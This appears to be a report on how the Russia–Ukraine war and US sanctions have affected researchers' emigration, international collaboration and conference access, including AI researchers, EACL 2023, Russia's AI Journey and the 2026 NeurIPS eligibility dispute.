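*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) examines Ukraine and Russia using OpenAlex, an open database of publications. It covers about 273,000 publications linked to Ukraine and 1.5 million linked to Russia, all from 2000 to 2023. Ding tracked authors through the affiliations on their papers and dated each departure to the year the author first appeared abroad for good.

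To see whether the war had increased departures, Ding used an interrupted time series. This method fits a line to the years before an event, extends it past the event and measures how far the later years differ from it. The difference can be a sudden jump, a change in the slope of the line, or both. Ding allowed for breaks in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine, and in 2022. The model is:

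Departures = β₀ + β₁(years since 1999) + β₂(2014 or later) + β₃(years since 2013) + β₄(2022 or later) + β₅(years since 2021) + error

The terms for 2014 and 2022 are zero before those years. β₂ and β₄ measure the jumps, while β₃ and β₅ measure the changes in yearly growth.

| Estimated change in yearly departures | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in 2014 | −581, not significant | −822, not significant |
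| Change in yearly growth from 2014 | +355 | +697 |
| Jump in 2022 | +1,120 | +3,294 |
| Further change in yearly growth from 2022 | +2,909 | +2,929 |

Departures of researchers from Russia and Ukraine grew gradually after 2014 and rose sharply in 2022. Ding argues that the growth after 2022, though similar in both countries, hurt Ukraine much more because its research community was already far smaller.

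The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Only two years of data follow the 2022 break, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the study can't show whether departures kept accelerating. The estimates also don't seem to match the counts. Added together, the estimates put Ukrainian departures in 2023 about 9,900 above the pre-2014 trend, but Ding reports just over 1,600 permanent departures from Ukraine that year. The estimates may be based on a wider definition of departure than the count.

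The definition, as printed, also excludes scholars who left because of the full-scale war. "Departed" scholars are those with no affiliation in their home country on any paper from 2014 onwards, and "stayed" scholars have no foreign affiliation in that period. Someone who published from Kyiv in 2020 and from Warsaw in 2023 therefore belongs to neither group.

Ding also found that, among researchers who stayed in Russia, the share of collaborations with Western and Northern Europe fell from 40.7% in 2013 to 35.0% in 2021 and 30.0% in 2023. The share with East and South-East Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.5% in 2013 to 12.6% in 2023. About half of the European decline came before the full-scale invasion, but the share fell much faster afterwards, by about five percentage points in two years compared with under six in the previous eight.

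The share of Russian papers written with China can rise because papers with Europe disappear, even without many more papers with China. At conferences, China has replaced little of what Russia lost. Science|Business found a record number of joint Chinese-Russian conference papers in 2022, but they made up only 1.5% of Russia's total.

Ding warns that the results are not definitive evidence of cause. The model has no comparison group of similar countries that were not at war, so it can't separate the effect of the invasion from that of other changes around the same time. Departures had already begun to rise in 2020. Ding suggests that some scholars saw the danger coming, but the pandemic also disrupted careers and publication in those years. Papers appear months or years after the work behind them, so some changes in 2022 may reflect earlier decisions. Moving the breaks by one year gave similar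 results, which reduces the concern about publication delays but not the other concerns.

### The decline before the war

*Has war in Ukraine isolated Russian science?* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia's share of the world's publications in Web of Science, a more selective database than Scopus, had been falling since 2019. The invasion can't have caused a decline that began three years earlier. The paper attributes the growth of the 2010s to a programme to push five Russian universities into the world's top 100, which also encouraged work with foreigners. The programme's successor, launched in 2021, set no targets for international collaboration.

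They also found that Russian researchers' ties to other countries remained fairly stable after the invasion. In a later Times Higher Education article, *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*, they reported that Russian researchers published 6,265 papers in journals indexed by Web of Science in January 2022 and 3,282 two years later, but the proportion with a foreign co-author stayed at around 40%. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) also found that the rate at which nine EU countries collaborated with Russia was largely stable from 2021 to 2024. The main exception was physics and astronomy projects involving several countries, where the rate fell from 16.9% to 14.8%.

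These results are compatible with a large loss of contact. If Russian researchers publish half as many papers and the share with a foreign co-author stays at 40%, the number of papers they write with foreigners also halves. The article based on the study by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) is more reassuring than the study's own abstract, which reports a "dramatic" fall in output and a clear decline in international collaboration in some areas.

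Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problems of Russian science appear to be domestic rather than geopolitical, citing dismissals, political checks on articles and the law on "foreign agents". But the government tightened much of this repression because of the war, so the two explanations overlap. And a slow decline from 2019 can't explain a fall of more than 40% in conference papers in one year.

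Sánchez Bachiller tried to isolate the war's effect within economics. The study tracked citations to papers that Russian-affiliated economists had published before the invasion, since the war could not have changed their content, and the same economists' later output. Citations and output fell by between 6% and 10% on average. This is better evidence of cause than Ding's, but it does not measure conference attendance.

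### Ukrainian researchers

The war has put Ukrainian scientists in physical danger as well as restricting their travel. In March 2022 rockets hit the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology, and Russian forces shot and killed Vasyl Kladko, the deputy director of a semiconductor institute in Kyiv, as he was helping his family flee. On 28 September 2026 a Russian drone struck the headquarters of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, killing two people and injuring seven, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Ukraine's government then asked foreign institutions and publishers to suspend ties with Russian research institutions.

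Ukraine's wartime exit rules also keep some male scientists from attending conferences abroad, even in nearby Poland. Women therefore presumably make up a larger share of the Ukrainians who travel from home to these conferences than before. Counts by affiliation don't show this because they don't include sex or age.

Foreign organisations have mostly tried to make attendance cheaper. The International Association for Vegetation Science waived membership and conference fees for Ukrainians, set up a research fund and stopped holding events in Russia and Belarus. LB.ua's *Відправити в бан* (2026) describes the work of Anna Kuzemko, a Ukrainian ecologist on the association's council. Nearly all her conference talks now concern the war's effects on ecosystems, and she sometimes does fieldwork close enough to the front to hear explosions. Fee waivers make it easier for researchers like her to attend,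 but they don't help colleagues who are not allowed to cross the border.

Scientists who can't travel may still publish with foreigners. *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) identified 32 highly productive researchers in the social sciences and humanities in 2023. Nineteen were men, all under 60. Foreign co-authors contributed to 71% of the group's papers, almost the same share as for the equivalent group in 2021. Of the 32 researchers, 25 published more in 2023 than in 2021. Poland was the most frequent partner in both years.

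This is encouraging, but the study included only people who were still publishing a lot, so it can't show how many colleagues had stopped, whether because they were fighting, had lost their laboratory or were looking after relatives. In Ding's broader count, the number of researchers publishing from Ukraine fell by 13,000 between 2021 and 2023, which suggests that many had. Some of that fall may be due to missing data, since OpenAlex had no country for 42% of all works from 2023, up from 35% in 2022.

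Unlike Russian researchers, researchers still publishing from Ukraine now work more with the rest of Europe. In Ding's data, the share of their collaborations with Western and Northern Europe rose from 18.7% in 2021 to 30.6% in 2023, and the share with Eastern European countries such as Poland rose from 19.0% to 23.2%. Russia, once the main foreign partner of Ukraine's academy of sciences, has dropped to ninth place since 2022.

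Research organisations, including the Max Planck Society in Germany and Italy's institute for nuclear physics, offered places to displaced Ukrainians soon after the invasion. But Ding found that in most of the main host countries, Ukrainian scholars increasingly appeared in the middle of the author list, which usually means a supporting role. Emergency fellowships tend to place people in existing teams instead of giving them their own. In many fields the first author presents the paper, so some displaced scientists may have less reason to speak at conferences, even in a country that holds plenty of them.

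### Gaza and Iran

Counts by affiliation would be at least as hard to interpret for the Gaza war and the conflicts involving Iran. A fall in papers from Gaza, Israel or Iran could reflect closed borders, refused visas, withdrawn invitations, sanctions or emigration, and an affiliation does not show which. The Russian figures cannot substitute for these counts, because part of the Russian fall came from domestic conferences and from a change in how the state assessed researchers.

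## What happened to AI researchers from Russia and Ukraine?

Russian AI researchers still publish at leading international conferences, but Russia's largest AI meeting now draws its foreign guests mainly from countries that have not sanctioned Russia, such as China and India. Ukrainian AI researchers have kept in touch with colleagues abroad, partly online, and in 2026 they held their own conference in Lviv. Few studies count AI researchers separately from other scientists, so some of the evidence covers all of science.

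### Russian AI research before and after 2022

Before the full-scale invasion, Russian AI researchers worked with Americans far more than with Chinese colleagues. *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions* (Vanian, 2022) cites a Stanford count of 911 AI papers with Russian and US authors in 2021, compared with 304 with Russian and Chinese authors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found a similar pattern in earlier years. The number of joint Chinese-Russian AI papers had grown faster since 2016, but it was still small compared with the number either country wrote with the United States.

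Moscow's AI researchers also had close ties to Western Europe. From 2016 to 2020 their most frequent co-authors worked at France's national research centre, the University of London and CERN, according to ISSEK. CERN's presence suggests this count includes many physicists who use machine learning to analyse their data.

Estimates of Russia's total output depend heavily on what counts as an AI paper. Vanian quotes a figure of fewer than 50 peer-reviewed papers for 2019, while CSET analysed 7,095 English-language papers from 2010 to 2018, or nearly 800 a year. The figures of 911 and 304 come from the same count, so their ratio of three to one is more reliable than any of the totals.

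No similar breakdown by partner country appears to exist for the years after 2022. Publication totals suggest that Russian AI research did not collapse. ISSEK found that the number of Russian AI papers in Scopus grew 10.9-fold between 2010 and 2023, compared with 7.2-fold worldwide. However, comparing only 2010 and 2023 could hide a fall in 2022.

The most recent figures come from a release by the Russian science ministry (Minobrnauki), *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. In 2024 Russian specialists published 111 papers at top-category AI conferences and 165 articles in top-quartile journals, where the target had been 90. The ministry was reporting on its own programme, and the papers don't show who travelled to the conferences.

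The Russian government's moratorium on judging research teams by their papers in international databases ran through 2024, but its AI programme still had a target for articles in those databases. AI researchers therefore seem to have kept an incentive to publish internationally that many other Russian scientists lost, so the 40% fall in Russian conference papers across all science may overstate the fall in AI.

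The closest evidence on AI researchers' international partners covers engineering as a whole. Ding found that, among researchers who stayed in Russia, China's share of international collaborations in engineering rose from 1.4% before 2014 to 12.9% after 2022. Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* counted 3,280 joint Russian-Chinese papers in all fields in 2023, slightly fewer than the 3,538 in 2022, although late additions to the 2023 count would probably close the gap. China became Russia's largest partner that year mainly because Russia published less with other countries.

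In March 2022 a Russian industry association estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left Russia, though most were presumably not researchers. Margarita Konaev of CSET told Vanian that the Chinese company Huawei, which already had AI laboratories in Russia, might now find it easier to recruit the engineers who stayed. She also said that Russia's AI engineers were generally reluctant to work for the military.

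### The dispute over EACL 2023

EACL is the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for researchers who study how computers process language. The organisers had wanted to hold the 2023 conference in Kyiv. They had also chosen Ukraine for the previous one, but the pandemic forced it online. In September 2022 EACL (2023) announced a move to Dubrovnik, Croatia, with the option to attend online. The programme kept a session and a workshop on Ukrainian language technology.

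The ACL had already condemned the invasion and temporarily cut ties with Russian organisations, which meant it would accept no sponsorship or exhibits from them. Russian scholars could still attend its events and publish in its proceedings.

Before the conference, the head of the Ukrainian company Unicorn Nest complained on LinkedIn about who was coming. According to the Ukrainian technology news site AIN.UA, the participants and workshop organisers included people affiliated with Russian organisations that the critics described as sanctioned. These included Sber, Russia's largest bank; AIRI, an AI research institute linked to Sber; the security company Kaspersky; and the Skolkovo science cluster. The critics argued that taking part would raise these organisations' standing and help them hire, and that Russia could use the same technology for its army and police. They also pointed out that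 the conference's sponsors, such as Amazon and Bloomberg, came from countries that had imposed sanctions.

According to the critics' summary of the reply, the organisers confirmed that the researchers would take part, and said they supported the researchers' access to the international scientific community and the development of technology. The summary may leave out some of the organisers' reasons.

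The reply was consistent with the ACL's policy, which treats scholars as separate from their employers. That separation is harder to defend when the ACL would refuse the employer as a sponsor, because the company's name still appears on the paper and in the programme. The physicists' union IUPAP lets Russians attend under IUPAP's name instead of their employer's. This would have answered the complaint about publicity, but not the worry that employees take home what they learn. However, the critics called the researchers "sanctioned individuals" when their evidence concerned only the employers, and a sanction on a bank does not automatically apply to everyone who works there.

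### Testimonies from the AI safety community

For AI safety researchers, only individual accounts exist, all from the first weeks or months of the war. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, moved to Kyrgyzstan, where flights and money transfers from Russia still worked. *I left Russia on March 8* (Turchin, 2022) describes questions at the border about the length of the trip and the date of return. Other travellers said that guards had read the messages on their phones. Turchin also wrote that a new law made expressing an unofficial opinion about the war punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Nobody had yet received such a sentence, but some people had lost their jobs or been held briefly under arrest after protests. Turchin planned to look for remote work.

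At about the same time, an anonymous user of an online forum asked for help for "a lot of" Russian AI researchers, in fields such as language processing and computer vision, who wanted to leave. They mainly needed job offers and help with moving. The user thought that relocating as many of them as possible would be good for AI safety, but did not explain why. One reader replied that an anonymous coordinator might not be trustworthy, and suggested that the forum's moderators vouch for the account.

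Another Russian researcher reported that a funder had cancelled their AI safety grant because of sanctions and asked for the unspent money back. By 15 March the researcher no longer expected to have to repay it but was still looking for a job. Someone familiar with the case believed that the law had required the cancellation and that another donor would step in. Sanctions can therefore take funding away from people whose work has nothing to do with the war.

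These accounts can't show how many people left or lost funding. They also come mainly from people who had left or wanted to, while those who stayed had good reason not to discuss the war in public. Russia probably had few AI safety researchers to begin with, since no Russian institutions were represented at the early conferences on AI risk.

### Where researchers in Russia meet now

AI Journey, held every year by the bank Sber, is the largest AI conference in Russia. The 2023 conference took place online. According to Business Today's *Sber's 8th AI Journey International Conference 2023* (2023), Sber made a point of inviting experts from South-East Asia and from BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. By November 2025 the conference was back in Moscow, and more than 1,000 people attended in person.

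AI Journey 2026 ran from 26 to 28 November. The first day was online. People could attend the other two days, on business and science, if the organisers approved their application, according to RIAMO's *Конференция AI Journey 2026 пройдет с 26 по 28 ноября* (2026). The organisers streamed the talks in Russian, English and Arabic. TASS's *International AI conference kicks off in Moscow* (2026) reports more than 30 foreign speakers, including specialists from China, India, Brazil, Serbia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Egypt. That list may be incomplete. The organisers had mentioned speakers from the United States the year before.

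Some of the foreign guests were academics, such as Anderson Rocha of the University of Campinas in Brazil and Ajith Abraham of Sai University in India. Others came from companies, including China Unicom and Telkom Indonesia. AI Journey includes product launches, a business forum and an exhibition, so it is more like WAIC in Shanghai than NeurIPS. Fall into ML, a machine learning conference at HSE University in Moscow, is more academic. It held its fifth edition in October 2026.

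Sber has also tried to build a lasting international network. Its AI Alliance Network started at AI Journey in December 2024 and added members a year later. At a separate meeting in St Petersburg, more than 50 experts from 17 countries worked on a forecast for AI science. A Sber executive, Andrey Belevtsev, told IT-Online that this had created a "BRICS+ AI community" and that joint scientific papers would follow. If they appear, those papers will be better evidence of scientific cooperation than a list of members.

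In July 2026 Sber held its own session at WAIC, where Russian researchers spoke alongside Chinese ones, including a professor from Fudan University. Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер предложил использовать конференцию AI Journey как международную площадку для обмена опытом* (2026) reports that Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chairman, used the occasion to offer AI Journey as a venue for international expert groups, including those of the United Nations. Ukraine would presumably object to the UN using that venue, since it had objected to the Russian member of the UN's AI panel over links to a state-owned bank.

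### Is advanced AI risk on the Russian programme?

Advanced AI was on the programme in 2026, but its gravest risks got little attention. The science day included a panel on what superintelligence is and when it might arrive. Argumenty i Fakty's *Быстрее, быстрее! Приоритетом развития ИИ на AI Journey названа скорость* reports that deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko opened the day by setting two tasks for science: creating the next generations of AI, and using AI to get from a hypothesis to a new technology faster. Speakers on the first day discussed jobs, decisions people should not leave to AI agents, and children's reliance on chatbots. Press reports of the three days mention no session on loss of control or on testing models for dangerous abilities.

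President Vladimir Putin spoke about risk at more length, warning of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which he said had surged in October, and of harm in the military sphere. Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey* adds that he wanted limits on what AI agents may do without a human. These concerns overlap with the IDAIS statement from London, which dealt mainly with cyberattacks, and with the Singapore principles for AI agents.

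But many of his other warnings concerned foreign influence. He worried that someone abroad could "press a button" and shut down the systems Russia relies on, and that models trained on foreign values would quietly spread them to millions of users. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported that he wanted Russia to set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its own models. That would be hard to combine with the international audits that IDAIS participants proposed in 2024, though Russian researchers could still compare testing methods with foreign colleagues.

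Dependence on AI also dominated a session on "super-AI" at another Russian technology conference in May 2026. RTVI's *«Люди перестанут думать»* (2026) describes a panel of philosophers and other experts discussing threats to "traditional society". Taras Varkhotov of Moscow State University predicted that people would lose the ability to think as AI took over the effort. Another speaker warned that whoever owns the language models controls how people interpret information. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s categories, most of these are systemic risks rather than loss of control.

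### Ukrainian AI researchers

*Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine* (2026) reports that the war forced 10,429 Ukrainian scholars, 12% of the total, to leave their homes. Of these, 5,542 went abroad and 4,887 moved within the country. *Ukrainian contribution to particle physics* (2025) reports that nearly 30% of Ukrainian scientists had to work remotely. These figures cover all of science, not just AI. AI researchers who need only a laptop and a rented server can probably work remotely more easily than chemists, except during power cuts.

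Computer scientists who stayed in Ukraine began working more with Poland mostly before the full-scale invasion. Ding found that Poland's share of their international collaborations rose from 12.4% before 2014 to 24.7% from 2014 to 2021, and then to 27.3% after 2022.

One group has kept meeting through the Ukrainian Natural Language Processing workshop (UNLP). Its second edition, held at EACL in Dubrovnik, accepted 15 papers. Romanyshyn, Ignatenko, Syvokon and colleagues (2023), in *The Second Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Workshop (UNLP 2023)*, wrote that the field had only recently begun to form in Ukraine and that isolated groups had done most of the work. One of the organisers was Oleksii Molchanovskyi, Ukraine's nominee to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*.

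In 2024 people in Ukraine could register for the UNLP workshop for free and join it from an underground auditorium at a university in Lviv (UNLP, 2024). The 2025 workshop was online, alongside the main ACL conference in Vienna, and had 20 papers by 57 authors. In May 2026 UNLP became a separate conference and met in Lviv (Romanyshyn, 2026, *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference (UNLP 2026)*). Men whom the exit rules keep in Ukraine can attend a meeting in Lviv in person, but foreign colleagues have to travel to a country at war.

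In January 2025, four Ukrainian universities held a Machine Learning Week in a relatively safe part of the Lviv region.

Foreign AI researchers have mostly helped by giving talks. From August 2022, Yoshua Bengio and others lectured in AI for Ukraine, an online series for the country's technology community. UADN's *Global thought leaders support Ukraine's AI community during wartime* reports that the proceeds would go to Come Back Alive, an organisation that supports Ukrainian soldiers. AI Helps Ukraine, a charity conference held online and at Mila in Montreal late that year, raised money for medical and humanitarian aid. Lectures like these give students access to leading scientists, but fewer chances than a conference to find a co-author or a job.

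The war also draws researchers towards military work. At least 1,518 Ukrainian scientists in all fields had volunteered for military service by early 2025. Some who still publish have turned to problems the war has created. In 2025, 22 teams competed to detect manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram posts. Papers at the 2026 conference covered the translation of legal and military texts and the spread of disinformation between Russian and Ukrainian channels. In another paper, Khandoga and colleagues gave language models English-language news and asked them to forecast the war. The models' predictions about territory were wrong 64% to 72% of the time, and adding Ukrainian military analysis partly corrected the error.

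Many of the other papers dealt with ordinary language problems such as grammar, idioms and dialects, so the war does not dominate the field's research. But published papers are a poor guide to how many AI researchers now work for the military. Someone who joins a secret project will probably publish little or nothing, and will look the same in the data as a colleague who has given up research.

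## What can sanctions and visa rules stop a conference from doing?

US sanctions can stop an American organisation from reviewing or publishing papers by people at certain institutions, even if its conference takes place abroad. For four days in March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS implied that the sanctions affected far more research institutions than they do. Visa rules can keep people out of the host country regardless of who employs them, and China restricts travel by some of its AI experts. None of these rules is specific to AI safety, and most of the evidence comes from NeurIPS, which covers all of AI research.

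### What each list forbids

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list). US persons must freeze any assets they hold for the people and organisations on it, and generally may not pay them, sell to them or provide services to them. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, organisations set up under American law, and anyone in the United States. OFAC also treats a company as listed if people or organisations on the SDN list own at least half of it.

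The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department often refuses. Other contact is legal. The export rules mostly do not cover research that is already public, or that a university does openly in order to publish it, so an American can usually discuss such research with an engineer at a listed company or write a paper with one.

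| List | Run by | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | OFAC | Almost all dealings, including services | Skoltech, a university in Moscow, since August 2022 |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Exports of covered goods, software and technology without a licence | Huawei, since May 2019 |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | OFAC | Trading the companies' shares | Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC |

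The last of these lists caused much of the trouble at NeurIPS. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unofficial analysis written during the dispute, explains that the list's legal effect is limited to investors. The list looks like one of sanctioned organisations because OFAC runs it.

The differences also matter for dialogues on AI safety. Huawei staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List in March 2025, a year after the academy co-hosted an IDAIS meeting. Western scientists can still legally meet people from both organisations, but an American laboratory would need a licence to give them restricted software. An American non-profit that invited someone from Skoltech would have a bigger problem, because even paying for the flight could count as a service to a listed institution.

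### Is peer review a service?

Most US sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress amended it in 1988 and 1994 so that the president cannot use it to block the import or export of information, such as books, films and scientific papers. People in the United States and people at sanctioned institutions can therefore read each other's papers.

The exemption covers finished material, but it does not clearly cover help in creating it, such as the reviewing and editing that a journal or conference does.

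OFAC once required American journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under a trade embargo. It reversed that ruling in 2004, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Journals run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering society based in New York, could then continue to review and copyedit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. However, Caixin Global notes that substantially rewriting a paper, or co-writing it with a sanctioned party, could still be a prohibited service.

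The 2004 ruling dealt with authors in countries under embargo, not with institutions on the SDN list, and no court has directly decided whether peer review is a service. In a 2024 settlement with GPE, a foundation that organises political discussions, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service, as long as no money changed hands and nobody gave technical assistance, among other conditions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* doubts that this helps a scientific conference much, because organisers assign reviewers, and authors get repeated comments on their work.

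Peer review at a conference seems closer to what OFAC allowed in 2004 than to what it prohibited, because reviewers criticise the paper and the authors rewrite it. NeurIPS nevertheless lists peer review, editing and publishing among the services it cannot provide.

Conference organisers have reason to be careful, because OFAC can fine an organisation even for an unintentional violation, and a deliberate one can lead to up to 20 years in prison. An organiser who is unsure can ask OFAC for a licence. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should have told researchers whether it had asked for an exemption. Even news of a refusal would have been useful, because it would have shown that the government, not the conference, had decided to exclude people.

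### IEEE and Huawei, 2019

IEEE had a similar dispute over the Entity List seven years before NeurIPS did. In May 2019, days after the Commerce Department listed Huawei, IEEE told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. The employees could still submit papers and go to conferences. IEEE was apparently worried that sending an unpublished paper to a reviewer at Huawei might count as exporting technology.

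The China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with IEEE's communications society, and some Chinese academics resigned from IEEE posts. IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, after the Commerce Department made clear that peer review was not a controlled service under its export rules. IEEE said it had only wanted to protect its members and volunteers from legal risk.

Because the government itself settled the question in 2019, other societies could rely on the answer. But the answer applied only to export rules and left open whether OFAC would take the same view of reviewing papers from an institution on the SDN list.

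### Five days in March 2026

The NeurIPS handbook came out on Monday 23 March. According to its original text, reproduced in *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, US law prohibited services to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", so the conference could not accept submissions from those institutions. The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool for the institutions' names.

That tool searches the SDN list together with OFAC's other lists. A search for Huawei would have found it only on the list about shares. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) names the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk among dozens of other Chinese entries. The lists were easy to confuse, and an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's report on the dispute put Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC on the SDN list itself.

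The China Computer Federation called for a boycott on 25 March and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule, as Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports. Many Chinese universities use that list to judge researchers' work, so the effects of removal could have lasted well beyond one conference.

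The protest spread on Thursday. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott and made the same threat about its own list, and the China Society of Image and Graphics condemned the rule. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference. An article from an account linked to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) also quotes this phrase.

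Some of the protesters were not in China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS, although she did not work for a listed institution or come from a sanctioned country. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, later told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive". NeurIPS posted a vague first response on Thursday, without an explicit apology.

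CAST withdrew its travel funding on 27 March and offered the money instead for conferences in China, or for international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics", as translated in Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*. It also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers, but left other Chinese academic societies free to judge the papers' merits.

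NeurIPS apologized soon afterwards, according to the Reuters journalist Baptista. NeurIPS (2026) said in the apology that the corrected policy was consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, another large professional society.

### What the corrected rule still bars

Under the corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference will not accept papers from anyone on the SDN list, or from any person or institution it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" someone on the list. It will consider papers from institutions the government has labelled "Non-SDN", including Huawei.

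Global Times quotes this narrower wording as if it came from the original handbook. That is probably a mistake, because Caixin Global described the broader wording on 26 March, the day before the correction.

The corrected text places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, a small but unfortunate error in a text meant to clear up a legal misunderstanding. It also doesn't define "affiliated", so the organisers have to decide whether the term covers a visiting lecturer at a listed university or someone who left last year.

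Baptista describes the SDN list as one often used against militants and drug traffickers, and The Wire China describes it similarly. The list has little effect on most Chinese AI researchers, but it does affect Russian ones because it also includes Skoltech and the bank Sber. Baptista reports that NeurIPS already barred submissions from listed organisations before 2026, so the correction did not help these Russian researchers. The Chinese societies that had called for the boycott were mainly defending Chinese institutions.

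NeurIPS attributes the overly broad rule to a miscommunication with its lawyers. The organisers withdrew only the part that the law had never required, which fits that account. But they did not apologise until Friday, after the threats from China had grown for two days, so the pressure of the boycott very likely made them act faster.

NeurIPS depends on Chinese researchers for papers and unpaid reviewing. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes 12% to 15% of accepted papers to institutions in mainland China. That share looks low given an analysis cited by The Wire China, in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025. The 2025 conference also needed more than 20,000 reviewers. Organisers can accept a larger share of papers if fewer are submitted, but a sudden shortage of reviewers would lower the quality of reviewing.

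*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* calls the 2026 settlement more fragile than IEEE's because it rests on the foundation's own reading of the law rather than a government statement. This is only partly convincing. Huawei's eligibility is fairly secure, since a ban on trading its shares has nothing to do with peer review. Huawei would lose that eligibility if OFAC moved it to the SDN list, but a government statement about the old listing would not prevent this. The uncertainty mainly affects people at institutions already on the SDN list. NeurIPS could accept their papers if OFAC confirmed that its 2004 view of peer review applied to them.

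Some critics wanted the foundation to leave the United States. Moving would free the organisation from American jurisdiction, but its American organisers and reviewers would remain subject to it as US persons. A foundation in Europe would also have to follow European sanctions.

### Did the boycott end?

The boycott ended in part. The China Computer Federation accepted the organisers' explanation, while CAST kept its measures in place, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*, which relays reporting by Nature. Dagens also says the federation "did not join the boycott", but the federation had called for one on 25 March and dropped that call once NeurIPS changed the rule.

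CAST had not changed its position by mid-April and appears to have announced no change since. Its measures make taking part less attractive but don't forbid anyone to submit a paper.

The informal effect may have been larger. Before the May deadline for papers, a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that deciding whether to submit was difficult, partly because co-authors in other countries and companies had different priorities. Another Chinese scientist, who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS, said many colleagues would not submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Both spoke anonymously, and neither could know what thousands of other researchers would do.

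Other Chinese researchers stayed involved. The organising committee NeurIPS lists for 2026 includes Yisen Wang of Peking University, a tutorial chair, and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group. Lijun Wu, a Chinese research scientist on the committee, wrote that Chinese researchers could not always tie their fate to rules made by others, but did not call for them to leave.

The conference opens on 6 December 2026, so there are no attendance figures yet, and NeurIPS does not appear to have published submission numbers by country. Overall demand appears strong so far. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, which it called a significant increase on 2025, and accepted 102. In-person places in Sydney and Atlanta sold out to the general public at one point, though the organisers later released places that authors and people on the waiting list had not taken.

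Neither figure shows whether fewer Chinese researchers took part. Submissions to the conference grew from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter, so growth elsewhere could easily hide a fall in China. A better test would compare China's share of accepted papers in 2025 and 2026, both at NeurIPS and at another large AI conference that had no such dispute. If China's share fell only at NeurIPS, the boycott would be the likely reason.

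### One paper, three institutions

Suppose a researcher at an American university writes a paper with one at Huawei and one at Skoltech. Both foreign authors would have been a problem under the handbook of 23 March, but under the corrected rule only the Skoltech author is.

| Authors of the paper | Handbook of 23 March | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| American university only | Eligible | Eligible |
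| American university and Huawei | Not eligible | Eligible |
| American university and Skoltech | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| All three | Not eligible | Not eligible |

OFAC's search tool does not cover the Commerce Department's Entity List, so Huawei's place on that list is not what would have kept it out in March. A Chinese company that was only on the Entity List would not have come up in a search. Its researchers would still have had reason to worry, because the handbook also referred to "trade restrictions", which could be read as including the Entity List.

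Listings change, so authors should check them again before they submit. OFAC's tool labels each match "SDN" or "Non-SDN", and only an "SDN" match makes an author ineligible under the corrected rule. The tool may not show half-owned subsidiaries, so an author who works for a company should also check whether a listed entity, such as a bank, owns it. Authors should search the Entity List separately on the Commerce Department's site.

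The three authors cannot solve their problem by leaving out the Skoltech author's name. If that person did a real share of the work, the paper would misstate who wrote it. They also can't decide later, because the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers forbids adding or removing authors after the submission deadline.

The Skoltech author also cannot submit as a private individual, because NeurIPS requires each author to have an up-to-date profile with current affiliations, including part-time and consulting work, and may reject a paper if a profile is incomplete. Attending under a scientific union's name, as IUPAP lets Russian physicists do, would not work under this rule.

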